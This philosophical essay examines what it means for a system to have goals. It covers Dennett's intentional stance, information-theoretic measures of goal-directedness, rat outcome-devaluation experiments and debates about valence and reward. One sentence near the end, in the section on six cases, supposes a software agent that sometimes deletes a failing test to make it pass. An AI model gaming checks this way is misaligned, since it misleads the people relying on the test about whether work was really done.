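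If a hungry rat has found the food box while exploring a maze, we can predict that it will go back there, because it wants food and knows where the box is. The prediction still holds after somebody floods the maze, and we don't need to know how rats move their legs to make it. We assume that an animal wants what is good for it only as a first guess, until its behaviour suggests otherwise, as it did when the thirsty mice drank a salt solution that dehydrated them.

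### What an attribution has to do

We can easily make up a goal for something that doesn't need one. In Dennett's example, we could describe the lectern in a lecture room as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would keep still, as the lectern does. Dennett rejects the attribution because it gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. Similarly, anyone who knows that marbles roll downhill learns nothing more from hearing that the marble wants to be at the bottom of the bowl.

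This test seems to depend on what we happen to know. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could calculate everything we do from the movements of our particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. If goals exist only for observers who can't do these calculations, we have none from the Martians' point of view.

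Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone and every vibration of the vocal cords. The market would have responded in the same way if the broker had dialled with another finger, or if another broker had placed the order. The Martians could find this out by repeating the calculation for each variation. But to say what the variations have in common, they would have to mention an order for shares, which means treating somebody as wanting to buy them.

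In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) thinks that Dennett should make this point a strict requirement. Under his *unity condition*, we can explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. A sea creature might, for example, wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. It may well get food this way, but we can describe everything it does as one movement in response to one stimulus, so we have no grounds for saying that it wants food. We would have grounds if it responded to many kinds of stimulus with many kinds of movement, and the episodes shared only the fact that food was available and the movement tended to bring it. Bennett allows for mistakes by including situations that only resemble, to the animal's senses, ones in which it could get food.

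The condition also helps to decide which goal to attribute. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it may want the other monkeys to climb a tree, or it may want them to realise that a leopard is near. Suppose there are several sensible responses to a leopard, and the monkey calls whenever the others could make at least one of them, even if they couldn't climb. Then only the second goal unifies the calls.

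A thermostat fails Bennett's condition, but Dennett prefers to put it at the bottom of a scale rather than rule it out. If we connected its control mechanism to different inputs and outputs, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" that the room is cold is hardly about rooms or cold. As we gave it more abilities, such as seeing occupants shiver, hearing their complaints and buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and its internal states would gradually come to be about temperature. Dennett thinks there is no moment in this process at which a real belief or desire first appears.

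### Why Dennett thinks the pattern is real

If an attribution keeps working, it must depend on some order in the behaviour. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what kind of order with a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars, but some of the dots are the wrong colour.

Sending somebody the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The alternative is to send the rule for the bars and a list of the wrong dots. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes 90 bits and the rule a few more. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming each one would take over 2,000 bits, but a more efficient code can cut the list to about 730. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, even an efficient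 list takes about 900 bits, so sending the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show how goals can be attributed to a pattern of cells on a grid. Each cell is either on or off. At the next tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on will stay as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. These rules are the whole physics of this world, and they are fully known. Yet somebody could in principle arrange roughly ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself.

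An observer who knew only the rules of the Game of Life would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could instead work out White's best move and expect the arrangement of cells that represents it. This prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly or be wrecked by stray debris, but it takes far less work. The example is also a reply to the suspicion that we talk about goals only because we don't know the physics, since we know all the physics of the Game of Life and can still find a chess player in it.

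Dennett leaves open what produces such patterns in people. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them. Dennett thinks we can doubt that such structures exist without doubting the pattern in behaviour. Many small processes could together produce roughly rational behaviour without any of them representing the reasons for it, much as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

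He thinks such attributions explain behaviour as well as predict it. Suppose a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. How many people come in depends much more on what passers-by take the sign to mean than on its colour or lettering, so the same sign would draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. We can test whether people's beliefs are a cause in the usual way, by varying them and seeing whether the crowd changes.

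The theory does, however, allow more than one real pattern in the same behavior. Suppose that Brown and Jones each have a scheme for predicting what Ella will do. Brown and Jones agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown's scheme implies that she will order the steak tonight and Jones's that she will order the lobster. When their predictions differ, each scheme is sometimes right. Both do far better than chance, and neither fails in a regular way that would help its owner improve it. Dennett accepts that both patterns would be real and that the choice between them would be up to the observer.

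McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, recalls objecting to the philosophers Bogen and Woodward, who held that the world contains relatively few phenomena although data contain many patterns. McAllister thought they had no coherent way to tell which patterns were evidence of a phenomenon. Dennett's standard raises the same question, since many descriptions of the same behaviour will be shorter than a complete record of it.

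### Bias or useful fiction

Okasha considers two less favorable readings of goal talk. It may be a bias toward seeing purposes where there are none, which scientists should give up, or a useful fiction, literally false but a good guide to research. His conclusion differs from one area of biology to another.

Okasha is most sceptical about the old debate over goal-directed processes, which covered processes ranging from the growth of embryos to the migration of birds. He doubts that these processes share anything more than a resemblance to a person trying to do something, partly because knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. He thinks goal-directedness could still be an objective feature of them if they all turned out to depend on an inner representation of the end state.

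He tentatively accepts that some animals really have goals. If inner representations cause much of what people do, our shared ancestry and similar nervous systems suggest the same is true of some other species. He thinks the charge of bias is fair in other cases. *Portia* spiders, for example, detour around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, as if they had planned the route. Experiments show they follow a simple rule about which way to move, based on the horizontal lines in view.

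Dennett could agree that the rule is the better description. In ordinary surroundings, it leads the spider to its prey by much the same route a planner would take. But an experimenter should be able to send the spider the wrong way by rearranging the lines, and anyone who thought the spider was planning would mispredict its route. The disagreement is over whether goal talk is still useful when it predicts behavior correctly. Okasha thinks that in this case it distracts biologists from how the spider finds its route.

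Evolutionary biologists attribute goals to animals as useful fictions. They explain why female rats kill malformed pups by saying that the mothers don't want to waste resources on them, but they don't mean that the rats think this. Okasha defends this way of speaking because it makes an assumption that could be false, which he calls *unity of purpose*, that an organism's traits all evolved because they contribute to one end, its own survival and reproduction.

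Some organisms lack this unity. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a variant X chromosome that stops them from producing sperm with a Y. This spreads the variant but leaves the fly with far fewer viable sperm. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs this to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated either insect as a single agent pursuing its own reproduction would misunderstand it. Most organisms suppress such conflicts well, so Okasha concludes that treating them as agents captures a "real pattern in nature". Dennett would agree, and would see less reason than Okasha to call their agency a fiction.

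### A score for goal-directedness

Dennett says that a good attribution predicts well, but he doesn't say how well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a maze with two ways to go. There is cheese to the left or to the right, with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. To calculate the score, we need to know how a mouse with this utility function would behave. We can't assume that it would always get the cheese, since a clumsy mouse may still be after it. So MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success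 that a mouse could have, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness, hence the name.)

The result is a *soft maximiser*, which favours the better option without always taking it. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

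where β measures how strongly utility guides the choice. In the maze, the probability that a soft maximiser takes the cheese path is

*p* = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

When β is 0, *p* is one half, and as β grows, *p* approaches 1.

Now take a real mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. For any *p*, the soft maximiser's improvement on a random guess is

0.8 log₂ *p* + 0.2 log₂ (1 − *p*) + 1

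The first two terms say how well it predicts the mouse, with 0 for perfect prediction. A coin-flip prediction would get −1, so we add 1 to measure the improvement. If we set β to 1, *p* is 0.88, which is overconfident, and the result is 0.24 bits. The best fit is *p* = 0.8, where β is about 0.69:

0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) + 1 ≈ 0.28 bits

This is the mouse's score. A mouse that always takes the cheese path scores 1 bit, the most that a two-way choice allows, and a mouse that flips a coin scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the first two mice are 0.19 and 0.69.)

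A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record of reaching or avoiding the cheese is an accident. Anyone who finds this odd can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents that cross a small grid towards a goal square while the wind sometimes blows them towards a cliff. The score fell towards 0 as the agents chose at random more often. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to a strip of several, although the agents were still behaving optimally, because more behaviours do well when the goal is larger. Scores also depend on how much there is to predict. A mouse that passes ten two-way junctions on its way to some cheese can score up to 10 bits, so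 it may outscore a mouse that passes fewer, even if both are equally intent on reaching the cheese.

If a system's goal is unknown, researchers can try a family of utility functions and keep the best score. They first have to choose which outcomes those functions may depend on. The score will be misleadingly low if they leave out the outcome that matters. Including the system's own actions makes the score trivially high, because any fixed behavior is optimal under a utility function that rewards exactly that behavior. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes.

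The marble shows how this measure differs from Dennett's idea. If we treat its rolling left or right as a choice, and the bottom of the bowl as the outcome, it scores 1 bit, as much as the perfect mouse, because we can predict anything that behaves regularly better than by guessing at random. The lectern test is more demanding, because it compares what we can predict using the goal with what we could have predicted without it.

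### Agents, devices and frames

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make a comparison closer to the one needed for the marble. They describe the same system in two ways, as a *device* that turns inputs into outputs by a direct rule, and as an *agent* that optimises some function. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. If the two descriptions start out equally probable, and the agent description makes the behaviour four times as probable as the device description does, the probability that the system is an agent is 80%. The marble would presumably be classed as a device, because a rule about rolling downhill predicts its behaviour just as well and is very simple. But the result depends on the probability assigned to each description before seeing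 the evidence, so Orseau and colleagues call it subjective.

Abel and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), argue that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts. They argue that whether a system has any of these properties depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about how to describe it. With a thermostat, for example, we have to decide whether the system is the switch alone or the switch together with the boiler. Orseau and colleagues calculate an answer after making such choices, whereas Abel and colleagues examine the choices themselves. Claims about agency can still be factual relative to a frame, just as a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. But the question of whether a thermostat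 is an agent is incomplete until we specify the frame.

### Cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They offer several variations on the mouse in the maze as counterexamples to MacDermott and colleagues' definition.

In one variation, there is no cheese, so a mouse that is looking for cheese can do no better than one that is wandering about. The formula gives such a mouse a score of 0, because if every action has the same expected utility, a soft maximiser chooses at random whatever β is, and so predicts no better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless conclude that the definition makes agents goal-directed towards anything beyond their influence. They reply that no behaviour could have scored higher in that maze, so the 0 doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. They are right, but MacDermott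 and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal. The mouse may be looking for cheese that isn't there, like Okasha's salmon heading for a stream that has dried up, and an observer could find out by putting the cheese back.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so it does as well as any stone in its position could. But under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, which fully answers the objection, as Rajcic and Søgaard more or less concede.

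In the next variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how we formalise the case. If we only consider whether the mouse ends up in the hole, it scores 0, for the same reason as the mouse without cheese. If we also record how long the mouse takes to get there, its choices may affect that time, and it could score above 0 for that. So MacDermott and colleagues can answer this case too, but only after deciding what counts as an outcome.

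The case is harder with two mice that can each smell the cheese and watch the other, and that move at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects from the first. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. The diagrams behind the score show which events influence which, and they can't contain loops. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the ways around this require further assumptions, such as whether the mice are cooperating, and quickly become too much to compute. MacDermott and colleagues could treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings, with fixed habits, but the resulting score would apply only against that particular rival. The problem also affects real systems such as AlphaGo, which faces an opponent in every game.

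The measure does not determine how finely to specify a goal, and results obtained with it make this problem more serious. In the experiment with the enlarged goal, MacDermott and colleagues also looked for the utility function that best predicted the agents' behaviour. Any of the goal squares would have satisfied the goal, but the agents headed for the nearest ones, and a utility function that valued only those squares scored higher than the one for which their behaviour was optimal. The narrower goal scored higher because it is harder to reach by accident. By the same reasoning, a mouse that always ran to the nearest piece of cheese might score higher for wanting that piece than for wanting cheese.

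Means and ends are similarly hard to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's events as for next week's, so the score alone can't show which of the two is its ultimate goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to use simulations to study how goal-directed behaviour arises among several agents. Their examples don't justify giving up on objectivity altogether. Once the choices and outcomes are fixed, the coin-flipping mouse can't score above 0 for cheese, however we describe it. The problem of fine detail counts against the idea that every system has exactly one correct goal, but Dennett gave up that idea when he allowed that Brown and Jones could both be right.

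### Goals that nobody attributes

Realists have a simpler complaint. Bedau argues that absurd consequences follow if a system is goal-directed only relative to somebody's interest in it. There would be no goals without human beings. Organisms that nobody has discovered would have no goals either, and merely caring about a marble would give it one.

These are good objections to the view that we create goals by attributing them, but not to Dennett's view that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone finds it. An undiscovered deep-sea hunter has goals if an observer *would* predict it well by attributing them, and woodpeckers had goals before there were people for the same reason. Caring about a marble also doesn't make attributing goals to it a better way to predict where it will roll.

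This reply brings Dennett closer to the realists, but they still disagree about malfunction. In Bedau's case of the diseased kidneys and muscles, anyone who cared only about prediction would say that the organs' goal is now 80% water, not that they are failing to reach 90%. Dennett could appeal to the design stance to establish what the organs are supposed to do, but then their goal would no longer depend only on what predicts their behavior. According to Bennett, Dennett makes a similar appeal to design for minds, holding that we can identify an animal's beliefs only with the help of facts about what evolution designed it to do. Bennett objects that people attributed beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution.

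Judging a system's goals by what best predicts its behavior gives a more plausible answer about Tugby's runaway weapon. The weapon counts as pursuing its victims, whatever its makers intended, because that assumption best predicts its movements.

### The six cases

On this view, the more predictive power we would lose by no longer attributing a goal to a system, the more firmly we should say that it has one.

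We would lose nothing by dropping goal talk for the marble. Dennett says the strategy works "at least a little bit" even on lightning, so he might say the same of the marble, but he wouldn't conclude much from it. An engineer can also do without goal talk for a thermostat, which Dennett counts as the most minimal case of a system with a goal and Bennett doesn't count as one at all.

Bennett would probably exclude the bacterium too, because one rule about when to tumble covers its whole approach to sugar. Dennett, who is willing to say that a clam believes there is danger nearby, would probably include it near the bottom of his scale. Saying that the cell wants sugar is a quick way to predict which way it will drift, but the tumbling rule predicts this too, along with what the cell does when the sugar concentration is even. The rat has a goal by either philosopher's standard, because it runs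 and swims with different movements that are united by getting it to the food.

AlphaGo is the clearest case among the machines, since its opponents had no better way to predict it than to assume that it wanted to win. On this view, AlphaGo has that goal even though winning does it no good, so the goal doesn't belong only to the people who use the program.

The software agent also has a goal, at least while it is working on the task. Someone who assumes that it wants the test to pass can predict that it will read the error message and try something else, without knowing what code it will write. Barandiaran and Rama would deny it goals because its own existence isn't at stake, but that doesn't affect how well the prediction works. There may be no answer to whether it wants the test to pass or wants the program repaired, even if it sometimes deletes the test and sometimes repairs the program.

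## Goals as internal representations organised by value

A hungry rat that knows a maze sets off for the food box before it can see or smell any food, so something inside the rat must be guiding its first steps. On the representational view, this is a brain state that stands for getting the food, and the rat has the goal because it is in that state. Defenders of this view think the rat's goal explains why we can predict its behaviour by assuming it wants food, whereas Dennett would say it wants food because that assumption predicts its behaviour well.

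### Goals without success or pursuit

A system can represent an outcome that never happens. If a salmon represents the stream where it hatched, that stream can be its goal even after the stream dries up, just as a person can remember a house that has burned down. The view also accounts for Tugby's dog, which was a problem for Nagel's definition because the dog would stay in the cave if the door opened. If a representation of being outside makes the dog paw, then getting out is its goal, even though it would change its mind when it felt the cold.

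People also have goals they aren't acting on. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, the cognitive scientist Castelfranchi (2022) gives the example of deciding in February to spend Easter in Capri. The person needn't do anything about it for weeks, and an observer would see no sign of the goal, but it already limits what else the person can plan for Easter.

Castelfranchi also counts as goals things that nobody can bring about, such as a sunny day. In an earlier paper, *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* (2016), he points out that a kiss from our mother can make us happy even if we neither asked for it nor expected it. He takes this to show that we can have a goal, and be glad when it comes true, without ever pursuing it. Rolf and Asada (2014) disagree in *Where do goals come from?*, a study of how robots could develop goals of their own. They define a goal as something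 an agent wants to achieve by its own action, which rules out a sunny day.

The dispute is partly about the word "goal". If a goal is what a system's behaviour is directed towards, then wanting sunshine becomes a goal only when it affects what someone does, for example by making them book a holiday somewhere dry. On this definition, the trip to Capri is already a goal in February, because the person would turn down another invitation for Easter.

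### One representation, two uses

Castelfranchi thinks beliefs and goals are the same kind of representation put to different uses. Someone hammering a nail into a wall has an image of the nail all the way in. They compare this image with what they see, and hit the nail again if the two don't match. The same image could serve as a belief if the nail were already in. Beliefs and goals have to be comparable, because otherwise the person could never tell when to stop.

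The philosopher Kathy Wilkes held that only creatures with language can represent goals. Castelfranchi objects that an image, such as that of the nail, can represent a goal without words. If Wilkes were right, the rat could not have goals on the representational view.

He also says that achieving a goal just means believing it is achieved. This explains well when people stop trying, but not when they succeed. If parents are wrongly told that their lost child is safe at home, they will stop searching, but they wanted the child to actually be safe. Whether a system has reached its goal depends on what the representation is about, and the system can be wrong about whether it has reached it.

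Abel and Ho describe two further features of goals, though they don't offer them as a definition. First, goals control behaviour rationally, by favouring actions that are likely to achieve them. This distinguishes goals from desires, which may not affect behaviour, and from habits, which may affect it in ways that aren't rational. Second, goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will still go on practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually. If they then learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch.

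To show that combining goals is different from combining behaviours, Abel and Ho imagine a rat in two situations. In one it wants a big cheese and a small blue cheese, and in the other the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has a best route, which bends to one side to collect the small cheese. If the rat now wants all three cheeses and averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To do well, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a route. A rat that managed this on its first attempt would need more than a store of old routes.

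The representational view can also distinguish goals that lead to much the same behaviour. In another of Abel and Ho's examples, one person aims to eat out less and another aims to cook at home more. The second may find planning easier, because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. So whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece might depend on how it represents its goal internally, even if everything it has done so far fits both.

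### The devaluation test

The classic test for habits is *outcome devaluation*, in which experimenters spoil the reward. In 1981 the Cambridge psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then used illness to make the experimental group averse to the food it had worked for and the control group averse to the free food.

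This design rules out general sickness or caution as an explanation, because rats in both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food they knew from the experiment. In the first of two experiments, the rats got the two foods on separate days. In the second, the foods alternated within each session, so the rats encountered both in the same circumstances. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing it pressed less than the control group.

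The argument depends on the lever producing no food in this test. If pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned from them that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. A rat with only a habit has a link from the sight of the lever to pressing, and the illness does not change that link.

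Later experiments follow similar steps. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, researchers gave rats a sugar solution for 30 minutes a day on three days. Each day they injected half the rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and the other half with harmless salt water. Over the next two days, each rat had two ten-minute tests with the lever but no sugar.

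*Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* compared rats that had become ill from drinking the reward with rats that had been ill at another time. Among rats that had worked for sugar, the 17 in the first group pressed significantly less than the 11 in the second (*P* = 0.026). Among rats that had worked for sugar mixed with alcohol, the result depended on how they had earned the drink. If it came after a varying number of presses, becoming ill from it also reduced pressing (16 rats against 13, *P* = 0.039). If a press earned it only after a varying length of time, becoming ill from it made no detectable difference (17 rats against 13, *P* = 0.53).

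When the researchers compared the last group directly with each of the other two, neither difference was significant (*P* = 0.25 for the sugar group and 0.16 for the other alcohol group). The groups' separate results fell on different sides of the usual significance threshold, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the last group had a habit and the other two had a goal.

Evidence that rats are acting from habit is more convincing when researchers also show that the rats dislike the food. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that had learned to use a signal to choose which of two levers to press. After lithium chloride made them ill, they ate far fewer of the sugar pellets. With no pellets available, they pressed as much as rats that hadn't been ill, and still chose the correct lever. When the pellets came back, they pressed much less than the other rats (*P* < 0.001). So they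 had the aversion, but it had no detectable effect on their pressing until they met the pellets again.

Satiety, like illness, can spoil a reward. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, the researchers let rats eat as much as they liked of one kind of pellet for an hour before the test. Because satiety wears off, they could test the same rat on another day after it had filled up on a different pellet.

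According to Dickinson, whether an action becomes a habit depends both on how often the animal repeats it and on whether the animal still experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A rat that always presses a lever at the same rate never finds out what happens when it presses less. The same lever press can therefore be goal-directed in one rat and habitual in another.

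Rats may also need experience to learn what an outcome is worth to them. In one experiment, rats learned two actions that led to different outcomes, and the experimenters later made them thirstier. The rats then tended to favour the action whose outcome they had already tried while very thirsty, a preference that greater thirst alone didn't explain. As with the mice that had to learn which fluid rehydrated them, the value rats give a drink can differ from its benefit to them.

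### What makes a represented outcome a goal

A rat that presses a lever less after an illness does so because it still connects the lever with the food. Representing the food led the rat to press before the illness, but now discourages it from pressing. So representing an outcome isn't enough to make that outcome a goal. The obvious suggestion is that the rat must also value the outcome.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed one version of this idea, the reward theory of desire. It holds that wanting something is treating it as a reward, meaning that representing it tends to produce the brain's learning signal. Suppose you want your team to win. When you hear that it has won, your brain signals that things have gone better than expected, and this signal strengthens whatever led up to it. You will probably also feel pleased, and you may have done something to help, but Schroeder thinks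 pleasure and action are normal effects of wanting rather than wanting itself. His theory therefore explains how we can want things we can't influence.

This view seems to imply, awkwardly, that a creature that could no longer learn in this way would have no desires. Suppose someone's learning signal stopped working while they were going to fetch a glass of water. If they still filled the glass and drank, it would be hard to believe they hadn't wanted the water. Learning may explain how the desire arose without being part of what it is to have one.

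In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Haas (2023) argues that the mind continually marks things as better or worse in order to select between alternatives, from what to look at to what to do. She borrows the terms "reward" and "value" from reinforcement learning to explain how we come to value things that aren't rewarding in themselves. For example, drinking coffee is rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans has value only because it leads to the coffee. Once someone has learned this, they don't need a separate reason to want to grind beans.

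Some of Haas's evidence comes from vision. When experimenters show a different picture to each eye, people see first one picture and then the other, rather than a blend. If one picture has been linked to a reward, people tend to see that one first or for longer, and if one has been linked to a punishment, they tend to see the other. Haas also cites work on memory, including a finding that people are better at remembering to do something later if they will be paid for it. She concludes that valuation is everywhere in the mind, but doesn't claim that all mental selection depends on it, because a single exception would refute that.

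This is good evidence that value affects much of what the mind does, but it doesn't show that everything we value is a goal. Someone who sees the rewarded picture for longer may not have been trying to see it. To form a goal, value has to combine with a representation of an outcome, and the combination has to steer behaviour towards that outcome.

Haas quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that classical computers "don't give a damn". She thinks this is basically right, and that giving a damn is a matter of assessing how things are going. If so, a machine could do it.

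### "This is good" or "more of this"

Philosophers disagree about what valence adds to a representation. *Evaluativists* think it represents something as good or bad to some degree, while *imperativists* think it is closer to a command. The imperativists Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward think that a pleasant experience contains the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one contains "less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself.

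Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, defends evaluativism. He compares valence to the rough sense of number that people share with many animals, which lets them see that one group is larger than another without counting. Similarly, his view doesn't require a rat to have the concept of goodness.

Which of these theories is true affects what our goals are. Suppose you run away from a bear. If your fear represents the bear's approach as bad, your goal can be to get away from the bear. If the unpleasant part of fear is a command to have less of this experience, your goal seems to be to stop feeling afraid. Carruthers warns that if valence underlies all our decisions, as some believe, imperativism implies that we are all hedonists, who do everything for the sake of our own experiences.

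His main argument is that the commands are unnecessary. When you are about to eat an apple, your brain predicts how good it will be. If the apple is better than predicted, your brain raises the stored value of apples, which affects what you choose next time. This explanation only needs to refer to how good things are. Valence also carries information about what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, such as food when they were hungry, and brains came to use valence as they do because it carries this information. On leading theories of representation, that is enough for valence to represent value. An imperativist would have to show that it also contains a command.

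He adds two arguments from psychology and neuroscience. If valence were a command, we would expect to find it in or near brain areas that plan movements or maintain active goals, but valence mostly involves other areas. And if a horrible experience contained the command "less of me!", people should look away from a gruesome accident, yet many can't stop looking.

These two arguments are weaker than the first. A general command to change one's experience might not be located near commands to move an arm. People might also stare at the accident because curiosity makes part of the experience pleasant, or because something else holds their attention despite the command. The first argument, though, relies on particular theories of what makes a brain state represent something.

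Carruthers also responds to cases where the same evaluation seems to feel different. A general and a saint both feel proud when a crowd applauds them, but the general enjoys it while the saint is mortified. Barlassina thinks this is a problem for evaluativism. Carruthers replies that the saint also evaluates his own pride, which he sees as a betrayal of what he stands for. This is plausible, but because defenders of the theory are free to add further evaluations, it is hard to imagine a case that would refute it.

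Outcome devaluation won't show whether a rat's aversion represents the food as bad, as evaluativism holds, or commands the rat to avoid the experience of eating it, because the rat would press the lever less in either case. But evaluativism fits better with how people describe their goals. Castelfranchi observes that we usually avoid treating others unfairly because we don't want to be unfair, not to avoid feeling guilty. The prospect of guilt may strengthen the behaviour without being our goal.

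### Whether value has to be felt

Pain is the clearest case for saying that value must be felt. A burn seems bad because of how it feels. If a robot stores the number −10 whenever something damages its arm, and moves the arm away as a result, nothing seems bad for the robot until it feels something. The number could just as well have been +10, with the rest of the program adjusted to match. On this view, unfelt value is a way of speaking about how a machine works.

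On the functional view, a state counts as valuing something because of its effects. Whether a robot represents damage with a plus or minus sign is arbitrary. Damage can count as bad in explaining the robot's behaviour because the robot tends to avoid it, learn from it and give up other things to prevent it, whether or not the robot feels anything.

Carruthers argues that even human valence can be unconscious. Suppose you are proofreading a dull article, come across the word "island", and start daydreaming about a holiday in the Caribbean. He thinks the word activated the memory unconsciously, and the memory's positive valence then drew your attention to it and made it conscious. If that is right, the valence affected your attention before you felt anything. He also cites experiments in which people learned to like or dislike things without being aware of what they were learning from.

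Someone who thinks value must be felt could reply that the unconscious signal becomes valence only when it reaches consciousness. The experiments can't easily refute this, because it is partly a claim about which state should be called valence. But the unconscious signal already affects what we attend to and what we learn, which is much of what value is supposed to do in an account of goals.

Many ordinary goals don't involve much feeling. Castelfranchi points out that turning off a light can be an important goal even though doing it gives us no particular pleasure. He thinks goals get value in two ways. We work out some of that value from the consequences and can give our reasons, as when we decide to take the train instead of driving. We simply feel the rest, as with thirst or the thought of a favourite food, and may not be able to justify it. The two kinds of value can conflict, since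 something can be very useful but not at all attractive.

He also thinks we normally pursue outcomes rather than pleasure. Pleasure, in his view, works as a learning signal that marks an outcome as worth pursuing again. A person who does everything for pleasure is possible but unusual.

So a system probably doesn't have to feel anything to have a goal. This doesn't settle whether failing to reach the goal can be bad for the system in a way that others should care about. The intuition about the robot's arm is much more convincing as an answer to that question.

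### Whether value makes goals or goals make value

If value turns a represented outcome into a goal, we should be able to explain value without referring to goals. But Haas defines valuation as depending on the agent's goals. For example, a cup of coffee is valuable to an agent who wants a productive morning, but not to one who wants a good night's sleep. The explanation therefore seems circular.

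Rolf and Asada put value first. They think a goal is a compact summary of what a lower-level system of rewards already favours, and that it doesn't create any desire of its own. In a simplified form, they write the reward for an action as

reward = −(goal − outcome)² + other terms

where the other terms depend only on the action or only on the circumstances. Suppose a robot's hand moves along a rail, and an object lies 10 centimetres along it. If the hand stops at 7 centimetres, the first part of the reward is −(10 − 7)² = −9. If it stops at 10, the result is 0, the highest possible.

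Engineers normally start with the goal and calculate the reward, but Rolf and Asada start with the rewards and look for a goal, and a way of measuring the effects of the robot's own actions, that would account for them. In one experiment, the reward depended only on how visually striking things were, not on reaching. Their system still learned to represent objects as goals, pick out its own hand, and reach.

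They also prove that any reward or value function can be rewritten in this way. This makes the method very general, but it also means that being able to describe a system's rewards in terms of a goal doesn't show that the system contains a representation of that goal. We would have to look inside the system to find out whether it does.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, emphasise the opposite direction of influence, from goals to reward. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one trying to reach friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. The skiers notice different things, consider different movements, and find different outcomes rewarding. For example, passing a gate on the correct side is rewarding only for the racer. Molinaro and Collins therefore define reward as a signal that measures how well an agent is doing at its current goal.

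Several studies support this view. People choosing the best item in a set decide faster when the items are more valuable, but people choosing the worst item decide more slowly. The items are worth the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from what people are trying to do. Runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the target time they set themselves. People can also treat a new and meaningless outcome as a reward, and learn from it straight away, if it fits their current goal.

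These findings show that adopting a goal changes what people find rewarding, but they don't show that goals come before all value, because people need some reason to adopt one goal and not another. The racer presumably took up the slalom because winning, or skiing, already seemed worthwhile. Molinaro and Collins think people choose goals partly by how valuable they expect them to be, and they admit that this makes their theory circular.
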